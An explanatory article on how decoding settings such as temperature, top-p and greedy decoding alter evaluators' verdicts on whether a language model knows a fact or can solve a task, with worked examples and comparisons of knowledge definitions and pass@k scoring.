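# How decoding settings change judgments of what a language model knows

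## How a language model's answer is chosen

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Tokens are words, pieces of words, digits, and punctuation marks. The network outputs these probabilities at each step, and a second procedure, called decoding, turns them into text. The main decoding settings are the temperature, the rule for discarding unlikely tokens, and the number of answers drawn to the same question.

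Researchers, companies and governments often report that a language model knows a fact, can do a certain kind of task, has forgotten something after training meant to remove it, makes things up, lies, or does badly on a test on purpose. The evidence for most of these judgments is text that has gone through a decoder, and the decoder's settings can have a large effect on it. With the same question and the same network, changing only the settings can make the right answer go from never appearing to appearing 40% of the time.

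### From scores to a token

Tokens do not correspond one-to-one with words or numbers. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) measured which numbers language models give when a user asks for a random one. Ansari had to score "17" both with and without a space in front, because in most models the two are different tokens with very different probabilities.

For each token in the vocabulary the network computes a score, or logit, which can be any real number. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

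$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token v, the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Using any other temperature is equivalent to raising each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. T = 0.5 squares them, which widens the most likely token's lead, and T = 2 takes their square roots, which narrows it. Every token has a nonzero probability at any temperature above zero.

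The decoder then needs a rule for picking one token:

- Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. The usual notation is T = 0, since this is where the formula ends up as T shrinks towards zero.
- Plain sampling draws a token at random, each with its own probability.
- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from those.
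- Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales, and draws.

Whatever rule the decoder uses to choose a token, it appends that token to the text, and the network computes a new list for the longer text. This repeats until the decoder chooses a token that marks the end.

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives these rules from a single problem, which is to find the distribution over tokens that maximises expected score minus a weighted penalty. With no penalty, the solution is greedy decoding. With a penalty on distributions that are too concentrated, it is softmax sampling, and the temperature is the weight on the penalty. Top-k and top-p also restrict which tokens can be chosen. On this view, every decoder optimises some objective, and the network's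 weights do not determine which one.

### One question under several settings

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and each possible answer is a single token. The model assigns a probability of 0.45 to Sydney, 0.30 to Canberra (the correct answer) and 0.25 to Melbourne. The softmax formula and the truncation rules then determine how often the model outputs each city.

| Setting | Sydney (wrong) | Canberra (right) | Melbourne (wrong) |
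|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 0.5 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| T = 1 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| T = 2 | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| T = 1, top-p 0.7 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| T = 1, top-p 0.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

People often lower the temperature to get more accurate answers, and this works when the right answer is already the most probable one. Here Canberra is not the most probable answer, so lowering the temperature makes it even less likely. Raising the temperature increases Canberra's probability a little, but never above one third, because the three cities become equally likely at very high temperatures.

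Top-p 0.7 gives the correct answer, Canberra, more often than any temperature does. Sydney and Canberra together reach 0.75, so the rule drops Melbourne and divides its probability between them. At top-p 0.4, Sydney alone reaches the threshold, so the result is the same as greedy decoding. Any p above 0.75 keeps all three cities and changes nothing. That includes 0.95, which the developer DeepSeek reports for its models together with T = 0.6, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026). With those settings, Canberra would come out 27% of the time.

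When settings are combined, the order in which they are applied also matters. Aboulalaâ notes that the convention is to apply temperature first and then truncate. With T = 0.5 and top-p = 0.5, the conventional order raises Sydney to 57%, which is enough to meet the top-p threshold alone, so Canberra never appears. In the opposite order, both cities remain after truncation and Canberra gets about 31%.

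The arithmetic in the table holds only for one-token answers. Ansari stresses that temperature acts on the scores at every position, so applying the formula once to a longer answer as a whole doesn't give its frequency. The probabilities in the example are also unusually evenly spread. In one of Ansari's tests, gemma-3-4b, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, had to pick a random number from 1 to 30 after the opening "Answer: ", and it gave 17 a probability of 1.000 to three decimals. In that case, greedy decoding and plain sampling at T = 1 give the same answer practically every time.

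### The greedy answer and the most probable answer

Greedy decoding gives the model's most probable answer when answers are a single token long, but it can miss the most probable one when they are longer.

Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The most probable second token has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. The best answer starting with A therefore has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the best answer starting with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy decoding picks A because it is the more probable first token, and it cannot change that choice later, so it returns the answer with probability 0.24 instead of the one with 0.36.

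Sampling at a low temperature has the same defect, because it favours the most probable next token at each step. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, describe it as a common misconception that a low temperature favours the most probable whole answers. In the example, the remaining continuations are two after A with probability 0.3 each and one after B with probability 0.1. At T = 1 the most probable answer comes out 36% of the time. At T = 0.5 this falls to 30%, while the greedy answer rises from 24% to 33%. Squaring the probabilities of the whole answers and rescaling them would instead raise the most probable answer to 51%. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a later paper also titled *Reasoning with Sampling* before its subtitle, note that sampling at a low temperature and sharpening whole-answer probabilities can give results arbitrarily far apart even for sequences of two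 tokens.

Karan and Du built a sampler that approximates the second procedure by repeatedly redrawing the end of an answer and keeping or rejecting the new version according to its overall probability. With this sampler, models without any reinforcement learning scored close to, and sometimes above, versions that had gone through it on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks. The sampler needs much more computation than a single draw, but it does not change the model's weights.

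Finding the single most probable answer is generally infeasible because there are too many possible texts to compare. Aboulalaâ estimates that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^470 texts of a hundred tokens. Beam search, an older method, approximates the search by keeping a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step.

### Why nucleus sampling came in, and why evaluators kept greedy decoding

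By 2019 it was clear that the most probable text is often bad. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search produced a sentence that repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Plain sampling produced text about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" that then drifted into nonsense.

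They traced the two failures to different causes. Repetition continues because each repeat of a phrase makes the next one more probable. The nonsense comes from what they called the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together get sampled too often. Aboulalaâ roughly calculated that if the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step, the chance of generating 500 tokens without drawing from it is less than one in a million. A single absurd token can throw off the rest of the text.

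Top-k sampling removes the least likely tokens, but a fixed k keeps implausible tokens where the model is nearly certain and discards good ones where many continuations would work. Nucleus sampling adjusts the number of tokens it keeps to the shape of the distribution. In tests on 5,000 passages from GPT-2, its output came closest to human text in predictability. Holtzman and colleagues wanted open-ended text that resembles human writing, which is a different goal from getting short factual answers right. The Canberra example shows that truncation can raise the share of right answers or reduce it to zero.

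*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes greedy decoding and nucleus sampling as the two common settings in evaluations, with greedy decoding preferred in mathematics and coding for fair comparison. Most evaluations took a single answer per question, because running and grading a model costs money. Greedy decoding suits that budget, but sampling needs more answers to give a stable score. *Light-R1* (2025) reports that when long-reasoning models were tested with 16 or fewer answers per question, scores for the same model differed by over 3 points between runs, so it used 64.

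Greedy decoding also looks repeatable because it involves no random draw, although in practice outputs can still vary at T = 0. Researchers still use it for this reason. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), which tests whether models can write out nested expressions and read them back correctly, uses greedy decoding throughout, partly because it removes the variation between random seeds. In a check on Microsoft's Phi-4 model, greedy decoding also gave the highest accuracy, with 35.7% at T = 0 compared with 13.9% at T = 1.

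In 2024, Song and colleagues also found that greedy decoding beat the average sampled answer on most of their benchmarks. On one school-maths problem about karate classes, a Qwen2 model's greedy answer was right while 89% of 128 sampled answers were wrong, the reverse of the Canberra example.

Greedy decoding can work badly for models that write long chains of reasoning. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, warns users not to use it for the thinking mode of its Qwen3 models because it can cause endless repetition, the same fault that Holtzman and colleagues saw in beam search. The effect varies by model. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), average greedy and sampled scores differ by at most 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math, but by 12 to 18 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a long-reasoning model, because greedy decoding causes it to loop.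 *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports higher scores with sampling for both its own model and the baseline, but still uses greedy decoding in its main experiment for reproducibility.

### Reasoning effort

Recent models have another setting, reasoning effort, that changes the answer. It controls how many reasoning tokens the model generates before its visible reply. OpenAI's documentation lists levels from "none" to "max", but the available levels and the default depend on the model. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept "none".

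Temperature and top-p adjust probabilities that the network has already computed. Effort works differently because reasoning adds text before the answer, which leads the network to compute different probabilities. If the reasoning in the Australian example mentioned that the federal parliament is in Canberra, the probability of Canberra might rise from 0.30 to 0.95, and greedy decoding would then return it every time.

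*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a question about where the band Oasis played its first show. Without reasoning, a model might give the same wrong venue in all eight samples. If it reasons first, it can write down details of the band's early days in Manchester, which can make the right venue the likely continuation.

Reasoning text can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On a benchmark of short factual questions, *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that final answers were correct 41.4% of the time when the reasoning text contained no false facts, and 26.4% of the time when it contained a false fact. Harder questions probably account for some of that gap. Sometimes reasoning effort makes almost no difference. In *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks models' statements against small simulated worlds, GPT-5.5 made false statements at a rate between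 4.8% and 5.0% at every level from no reasoning to high.

An evaluator who sends the same request to Claude Opus 5.5 and an earlier Opus model can change the effort level without noticing. If the request omits the effort setting, it runs at medium on Opus 5.5 and at high on earlier Opus models, according to *Effort*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation.

Suppose two evaluators ask the same model for the capital of Australia. One uses greedy decoding, gets Sydney, and reports that the model does not know the capital. The other samples ten answers at T = 1, has a 97% chance of seeing Canberra at least once, and may well report that the model does know it. Both ran the test correctly. "Know" and the other words used in such reports need definitions, and each raises the question of whether the verdict is about the model alone or about the model together with its decoding settings.

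## What it means to say that a model knows a fact

Researchers have no agreed test for whether a language model knows a fact. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) mapped five philosophical definitions of knowledge onto language models. They also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, and the two groups preferred different definitions. Evaluators mostly use simpler tests, each with a method for getting answers or scores from the model and a rule for turning them into a verdict. The two evaluators who disagreed about Canberra used different decoding and different rules.

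### One greedy answer

The simplest test takes a single answer and checks it. Fierro and colleagues cite work from 2019 by Petroni and colleagues, who gave models sentences such as "The capital of Germany is" and credited them with the fact if they filled in the right word. With greedy decoding, the definition is:

$$M \text{ knows } (q, a) \iff \text{greedy}_M(q) \equiv a$$

Here M is the model, q is the question, a is the correct answer, and ≡ means that two answers have the same meaning.

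This test takes little compute, but it uses almost none of the information in the distribution. A model passes if it gives the right answer a probability of 0.31 and a wrong one 0.30, and fails if those numbers are swapped. With longer answers, a model can fail even when the right answer is the most probable, as in the earlier two-token example. The result can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Fierro and colleagues point out that a model may complete the sentence about Germany with Berlin, then give Hamburg when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called".

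### SliCK: greedy and sampled answers to ten prompts

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when further training includes facts that are new to a model. To identify which facts are new, the paper introduces SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), a method that sorts facts into four categories.

For each question they built ten prompts, each with four solved examples of similar questions. From each prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature T = 0.5 from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. P(T = 0) is the share of the 10 greedy answers that are right, and P(T > 0) is the share of the 160 sampled answers that are right.

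| Category | Definition | Example from their data |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P(T = 0) = 1 | Who founded Science of Mind? Every greedy answer is Ernest Holmes, which is right. |
| MaybeKnown | 0 < P(T = 0) < 1 | What is the capital of Toledo District? Some greedy answers are Belmopan and some are Punta Gorda, which is right. |
| WeaklyKnown | P(T = 0) = 0 and P(T > 0) > 0 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? The greedy answers include film director and actor, but some samples are journalist, which is right. |
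| Unknown | P(T = 0) = 0 and P(T > 0) = 0 | Where is Benedict located? No answer is Hubbard County, which is right. |

The distinction between HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown depends on how greedy answers vary with the examples in the prompt, not on sampling. The WeaklyKnown category does depend on decoding, because an evaluator who used only greedy decoding would classify those facts as Unknown. For a version of Google's PaLM 2 model, 17% of the facts were WeaklyKnown and 36% were Unknown.

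Gekhman and colleagues count the top three categories as known, reasoning that a model must have some association with a fact if it sometimes gives the right answer. The word "never" in their description of Unknown is too strong. Softmax gives every token some probability, so repeated sampling would eventually produce the right answer unless top-k removes one of its tokens. In practice, "never" means not once in 170 tries. If sampling gives the right answer 1% of the time and greedy decoding misses it, the fact still has about a one in five chance of being classified as Unknown.

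They acknowledge that the categories can't be checked against a ground truth, because nobody has one for what a model knows. They could check whether the model still failed on the Unknown facts after training on other facts, and it got at most 3.2% of them right. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) still uses SliCK, but its main experiments keep only the HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. This leaves out the WeaklyKnown facts, on which greedy decoding and sampling disagree.

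### Most answers right, for every phrasing

The definition in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* is stricter. The evaluator draws eight answers to each question at T = 1, and a judge model marks them. The question's grade is:

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

Here $c_q$ is the number of correct answers and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. Partly correct answers and refusals count as neither, so a model that declines six times and is right twice gets a perfect grade. The model knows the fact f if every question about it gets a grade above one half:

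$$M \text{ knows } f \iff g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q_f$$

The set $Q_f$ has four questions, two phrasings in each direction. For Canberra, these could be "What is the capital of Australia?", "Which country has Canberra as its capital?" and a more conversational version of each. A model that fails any of the four is counted as not knowing the fact.

The paper has a separate and weaker definition for whether the model has stored the fact at all, which it calls encoding:

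$$M \text{ encodes } f \iff g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one } q \in E_f$$

The set $E_f$ has two tasks, and both show the model the passage in which the fact originally appeared, cut off before the answer. In one task the model continues the passage, and in the other it answers a question about it. The model must respond without reasoning first, because reasoning might let it work out the answer from other facts. Evaluators can test knowledge both with and without reasoning.

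A fact counts as a recall failure if the model passes the encoding test for it but fails the knowing test. Suppose the model in the Australian example gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 after a passage about the federal parliament. It would pass the encoding test more than 99% of the time, although it usually gets the plain question wrong. If reasoning raised the probability of Canberra to 0.95 on all four questions, the model would almost always pass the knowing test, and the fact would count as known only with reasoning.

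*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) uses a looser rule. The evaluator draws ten answers and treats the fact as known if no wrong answer appears more often than the right one, even if the right one makes up well under half of the draws. The evaluator counts all wordings of the right answer together but counts each wording of a wrong answer separately, so "Sydney" and "Sydney, New South Wales" would be two different answers. In the Australian example, with ten draws at T = 1, Canberra would come first or tie for first 28% of the time, so two evaluators with identical settings could easily get opposite verdicts.

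### At least one right answer

A much more lenient test requires only one correct answer. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, asked a Llama model for the official identifiers of medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. They measured its accuracy with greedy decoding and, separately, credited it with "latent knowledge" of a term if at least one of 50 samples at T = 1 was correct.

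If each sample is right with probability p, the chance of passing with k samples is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Pass@k measures the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. For Canberra, with p = 0.30, this probability rises from 97% with ten samples to almost 100% with fifty.

A model could pass by luck if it is given enough samples. If it picked at random from roughly 200 capitals, it would pass 22% of the time with 50 samples and 99% of the time with 1,000. The philosophical definitions that Fierro and colleagues review generally exclude lucky guesses, either because a guess is not a belief or because the guesser has no justification for it. Luck matters less for medical identifiers. The ontology that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used has 18,961 terms, so a model picking at random among their identifiers would pass only 0.3% of the time with 50 samples. A sample count that is reasonable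 for medical identifiers can therefore be far too generous for capitals.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid basing the verdict on any one generated answer. They collect a set of candidate answers, use the model to score each one, and check whether the right ones score higher than the wrong ones:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\, \tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q, a) > S(q, \tilde{a})\right]$$

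Here Ω is the set of all pairs of a right answer a and a plausible wrong answer ã, and S is the scoring method. The bracket equals 1 if the right answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, so $K_q$ is the share of pairs that S ranks correctly. K is the average of $K_q$ over all phrasings of the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if K = 1 and 0 otherwise.

The score can be external or internal. External scores use the model's output probabilities. One is the probability of generating the answer, with or without an adjustment for length. Another, P(True), is the probability that the model labels a proposed answer as correct when prompted to check it. Internal scores use the hidden states, the intermediate numbers the network computes to produce its output. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the hidden states to estimate whether an answer is correct. They trained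 it on facts other than those being tested so that it could not learn the test answers.

This makes it possible to compare what a model has stored with what it expresses. A model has "hidden knowledge" if an internal score gives a higher average K over a set of facts than every external score does, by a margin too large to be noise.

One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidates were two right answers (Volvo and Volvo Buses) and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. Google's Gemma 2 9B model gave these results:

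| Scoring method | Top-scoring answer | Pairs in the right order | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | BMW (wrong) | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for length | BMW (wrong) | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| P(True) | BMW Group (wrong) and Volvo Buses (right), tied | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe on hidden states | Volvo Buses (right) | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The model knows the fact perfectly according to the probe, but it gave BMW a probability of 0.761 and Volvo 0.012. Greedy decoding would therefore return BMW, and 50 samples at T = 1 would have about a 45% chance of including Volvo.

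*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* calls it an open question whether methods based on internal states, such as probes, reliably show that a model has stored a fact. A probe might, for instance, detect that the model is uncertain without identifying the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing candidate answers to the same question, since general uncertainty would not help much in telling them apart.

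### Five verdicts on Canberra

If the probabilities in the Australian example (0.45 for Sydney, 0.30 for Canberra and 0.25 for Melbourne) hold for every prompt and phrasing, the five definitions give these verdicts:

| Definition | Decoding it presupposes | Typical result | Does the model know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The greedy answer is right | T = 0, one answer | Sydney | No |
| SliCK | T = 0, and T = 0.5 with top-k 40 | No greedy answer right, about 41 of 160 samples right | WeaklyKnown, which counts as known |
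| More than half right, for every phrasing | T = 1, eight answers per question | Two or three of eight right | No |
| At least one of k right | T = 1, here k = 50 | About 15 of 50 right | Yes |
| Right answers rank above wrong ones, by output probability | No draw needed to score the answers | Canberra beats Melbourne and loses to Sydney | Half (K = 0.5, K* = 0) |
| The same, by internal states | No draw needed to score the answers | Depends on the probe | Could be anything from K = 0 to K = 1 |

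The last definition has two rows because its result depends on the scoring method. The output probabilities alone do not determine how a probe would rank the cities.

The lenient and strict sampling tests can disagree even on the same eight answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* distinguishes availability, meaning that a right answer turns up at all, from robustness, meaning that right answers turn up consistently. At T = 1, the right answer, Canberra, is available but far from robust. The chance that at least one of eight answers is Canberra is 94%, but it falls to 74% for at least two, 45% for at least three, and 6% for at least five, which the more-than-half rule requires.

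None of these five tests checks facts that follow from the one in question, so a model could pass them all without meeting the philosopher Crispin Sartwell's definition of knowledge, which Fierro and colleagues include. Sartwell defines knowledge as true belief and requires beliefs to fit together. A model that knows Canberra is Australia's capital must also accept what follows from that fact, such as that Canberra is in Australia, and must not accept anything that contradicts it.

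### Can temperature change what a model knows?

People who explain temperature often say it affects only how a model samples. *The temperature parameter* (University of New Mexico, 2026), a teaching page, states that temperature "doesn't change what the model knows". The reasoning starts from softmax and has three premises, some more secure than others.

The premise that the network computes its scores before temperature is applied holds for each token. Temperature doesn't change the weights or the scores the network computes for a given text. But it can change which tokens the model writes early on, including any reasoning, and the scores for the rest of the answer depend on those tokens.

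Another premise, that dividing the scores by the temperature loses no information, is true only when the temperature is above zero. The tokens then stay in the same order, and anyone who has the full list of probabilities and knows the temperature can recover the original probabilities. At T = 0, only the top token is left. Truncation also removes information. At top-p 0.4, for example, Canberra would never be sampled. Even when information is still in the distribution, evaluators may not see it, because they usually see a limited number of answers.

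The remaining premise, which is the disputed one, is that what a model knows depends only on its weights, or on its whole distribution. Accepting it is a choice about what "know" should mean, which the mathematics of softmax cannot settle.

Anyone who accepts that premise can accept the conclusion. It fits the definition of belief in Fierro and colleagues, under which a model believes a claim if it gives the claim high confidence relative to the alternatives. If confidence means the model's own probabilities, Canberra is less probable than Sydney whatever temperature the evaluator picks. The conclusion also fits a ranking by internal states, because a probe can score a given answer without sampling.

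Temperature can change the ranking of answers by output probability when they are longer than one token, although the order of one-token answers is the same at every temperature above zero. In the two-token example, the best answer starting with B is more likely than the best one starting with A at T = 1, but less likely at T = 0.5. If the B answer were right and the A answer wrong, the pair would count towards K at T = 1 but not at T = 0.5. The definition in *Inside-Out* avoids this problem because it uses the model's own probabilities, which are the ones at T = 1.

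If knowing a fact means producing it, the claim about temperature is false. Suppose the Australian probabilities were swapped, with 0.45 for Canberra and 0.30 for Sydney. The model would output Canberra 45% of the time at T = 1 and 57% of the time at T = 0.5. With enough samples, under a rule that requires the correct answer more than half the time, the model would count as not knowing the capital at T = 1 but knowing it at T = 0.5.

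When the right answer is not the most probable one, lowering the temperature instead makes a model less likely to pass the at-least-one test. With the original probabilities, 50 samples are practically certain to include Canberra at T = 1. The chance falls to 58% at T = 0.1, 1.5% at T = 0.05 and zero at T = 0.

The most extreme output-based view is that a model knows whatever it outputs, which Fierro and colleagues mention as a possible reading of the philosopher Timothy Williamson. On this view, the model's knowledge could change with each sampled output, even at a fixed temperature.

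A defender of the claim could reply that a good behavioural definition specifies its temperature. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses T = 1, so lowering the temperature in a chat product doesn't change whether a fact meets that definition. The temperature is part of the test, and the model's knowledge stays the same. This reply works, but it means that an evaluator who runs the same test at T = 0.5 is measuring a different property under the same name, and that "the model knows this fact" is incomplete without the temperature.

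### What each kind of definition is good for

Behavioural definitions, which look only at answers, have the big practical advantage of working on closed models. Most companies do not give outsiders their models' token probabilities, let alone hidden states. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* gives this as one reason for drawing repeated samples. Testing a leading model on all 2,150 facts in the paper's benchmark, WikiProfile, costs about $500.

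Behavioural tests also match how people use models. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia sees an answer, not a ranking, and gets no benefit from the network having Canberra stored somewhere if it answers something else. A behavioural test at the settings people will actually use seems clearly right for deciding whether to rely on a model's answers. Its weakness is noise: eight samples per question are enough to estimate the share of WikiProfile questions with a grade above one half to within about half a percentage point, but the verdict on an individual fact can still change from run to run.

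Ranking definitions instead suit the question of what a model contains. They do not depend on which answer was sampled, and they distinguish a near miss from total ignorance. This matters if the concern is that a model might later reveal something it does not normally say, a risk that Gekhman and colleagues raise in *Inside-Out*. However, a probe needs access to the model's hidden states, and every question needs a large set of candidate answers, each labeled for correctness. The computing power required limited their study to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

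Ranking definitions also depend partly on decoding, because the candidate answers have to be generated. In the Australian example, K by output probability is 0.5 with all three cities on the list, but 0 if Melbourne is missing. Gekhman and colleagues built their lists from one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at T = 1, and added the correct answer by hand if it had not appeared. To train the probe, they chose questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, then sampled wrong answers to those questions at T = 2. Other settings would have produced different candidates and a different probe, and possibly a different K for the same model.

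## Capability scores from one answer, the average answer and the best of many

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The same score of 50% can mean that the model's usual answer is right on half the problems, that a randomly drawn answer is right half the time on average, or that at least one of several attempts is right on half the problems.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, illustrate the difference with two imaginary models. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. With ten sampled answers per problem, their expected scores are:

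| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of one sampled answer | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of ten answers right | 99.9% | 50% |
| More than half of ten answers right | 38% | 50% |
| All ten answers right | 0.1% | 50% |

Greedy decoding would give model B a score of 50%, but model A could score anywhere from 0% to 100%, because a 50% success rate does not determine whether the one answer greedy decoding returns is right.

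### Pass@k and its estimator

The second row of the table is pass@10. Chen and colleagues introduced pass@k in 2021 to score programs written by OpenAI's Codex model, according to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as that of Dragoi and colleagues. For a benchmark of N problems, pass@k is the chance of at least one right answer, averaged over the problems, where p_i is the model's success rate on problem i:

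$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(1 - (1 - p_i)^k\right)$$

The formula has to be applied to each problem before averaging. Models A and B have the same average success rate, so putting that average into the formula would wrongly give them the same pass@10.

Evaluators do not know p, so they draw n answers to each problem and count the number c that are right. Using c/n in place of p gives results that are too low on average. Canberra, with p = 0.30, has a true pass@5 of 83%, but over many runs of ten draws each, this estimate would average 76%, because a run with few right answers lowers the estimate more than a run with many right answers raises it.

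The standard estimator avoids this bias by counting groups of answers:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose k of the n answers, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones. The result is the share of groups of k that contain at least one right answer. Each group is a set of k independent draws, so this share equals the true pass@k on average. For example, if three of ten answers are right, 21 of the 252 groups of five contain only wrong answers, and the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. Another run of ten draws could give a much lower figure, so these estimates need error bars.

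The estimator requires independent draws, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that n should be reasonably large relative to k. When n equals k, the estimator is 1 if any answer is right and 0 otherwise. The paper also criticises a misuse in which n is the number of test cases for a single program rather than the number of attempts at writing it.

### Majority voting and requiring every answer to be right

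In majority voting, the evaluator draws k answers and takes the most common one as the model's answer. Dragoi and colleagues distinguish cons@k, which requires the most common answer to be right, from maj@k, which requires more than half to be right.

Voting and pass@k can move in opposite directions as the sample count grows. In the Australian example, more samples bring pass@k for Canberra closer to 100% but make Sydney more likely to win the vote. If the two cities' probabilities were swapped, voting would raise a 45% success rate to nearly 100%. Voting also needs answers that can match each other, such as numbers or cities, whereas two correct programs are rarely identical.

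The strictest rule requires all k answers to be right, which has probability p^k. A model that is right 90% of the time gets ten out of ten only 35% of the time. The same counting argument gives an unbiased estimator, C(c, k)/C(n, k). This measure suits tasks that a model must repeat many times and in which one mistake has serious consequences.

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. Cover@τ includes any problem the model could ever solve when τ is just above 0, but only those it solves almost every time when τ is near 1. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 1 all the weights are equal. At k = 10, 89% of the weight is on success rates below 20%, so a high pass@10 is very weak evidence of reliability.

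### How far greedy and sampled scores differ

Song and colleagues measured the difference in 2024. They compared greedy decoding with sampling at T = 1 and no truncation, drawing between 16 and 128 answers per question. They tested seven chat models on six benchmarks, and three of those models on a seventh. For three of the models, the greedy score and the average sampled score were:

| Benchmark | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
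|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.6 / 84.1 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.7 / 48.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.5 / 83.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 83.5 / 72.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 82.6 / 82.4 | 47.8 / 50.7 | 64.4 / 61.7 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 80.1 / 75.2 | 23.5 / 18.4 | 23.7 / 16.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (simpler open-ended requests) | 49.6 / 50.1 | 26.8 / 29.2 | 18.2 / 19.1 |

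Greedy decoding's lead over sampling was largest in programming, where one bad token can break a program. On AlpacaEval, sampling did slightly better for six of the seven models. The choice of decoding could also change which model scored higher. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2 narrowly beat Llama-3 with greedy decoding but lost to it with sampling.

The best of many samples scored far higher than either. With 128 samples, Llama-3-8B produced at least one working program for 92.1% of the HumanEval problems, compared with an average score of 31.8%. It reached 98.3% on GSM8K with 128 samples and 90.3% on MMLU-Redux with 32. All three best-of-many scores are higher than GPT-4-Turbo's average scores.

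However, picking the best sample in this way requires the answer key or the hidden tests. Song and colleagues also used two reward models, which are trained to rate answers, to choose from Llama-3's samples. The chosen answers scored only 60% to 62% on HumanEval, compared with 58.5% for greedy decoding, but 84% to 86% on GSM8K. Whether a high pass@k is useful in practice depends on whether someone can tell which of the k answers is right.

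These models are now old, and in later experiments sensitivity to temperature varied a lot across models and tasks. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, tested twelve open models on six abilities at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9. In summarisation, the largest relative change in score across temperatures was 154% among models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, but only 4% among those with 40 to 80 billion. In translation, the figures were 192% and 77%. Low temperatures were not always best, since medium and large models did slightly better on causal reasoning at T = 1.3. Much of the variation in the small models probably comes from temperatures well above those most people use.

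*Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) compared sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, with a dense model, which uses all of them, on 240 arithmetic problems that had to be answered with only a number. Going from greedy decoding to T = 1 hardly changed the accuracy of Mixtral-8x7B, a sparse model (30.4% to 30.3%), or Qwen2.5-3B, the dense one (11.7% to 12.1%). OLMoE-7B, another sparse model, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. Grover attributes the difference to instruction tuning, which only OLMoE lacked. That is plausible, but OLMoE was also the weakest model, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The other two models may also have been stable because short answers leave few chances to draw a bad token.

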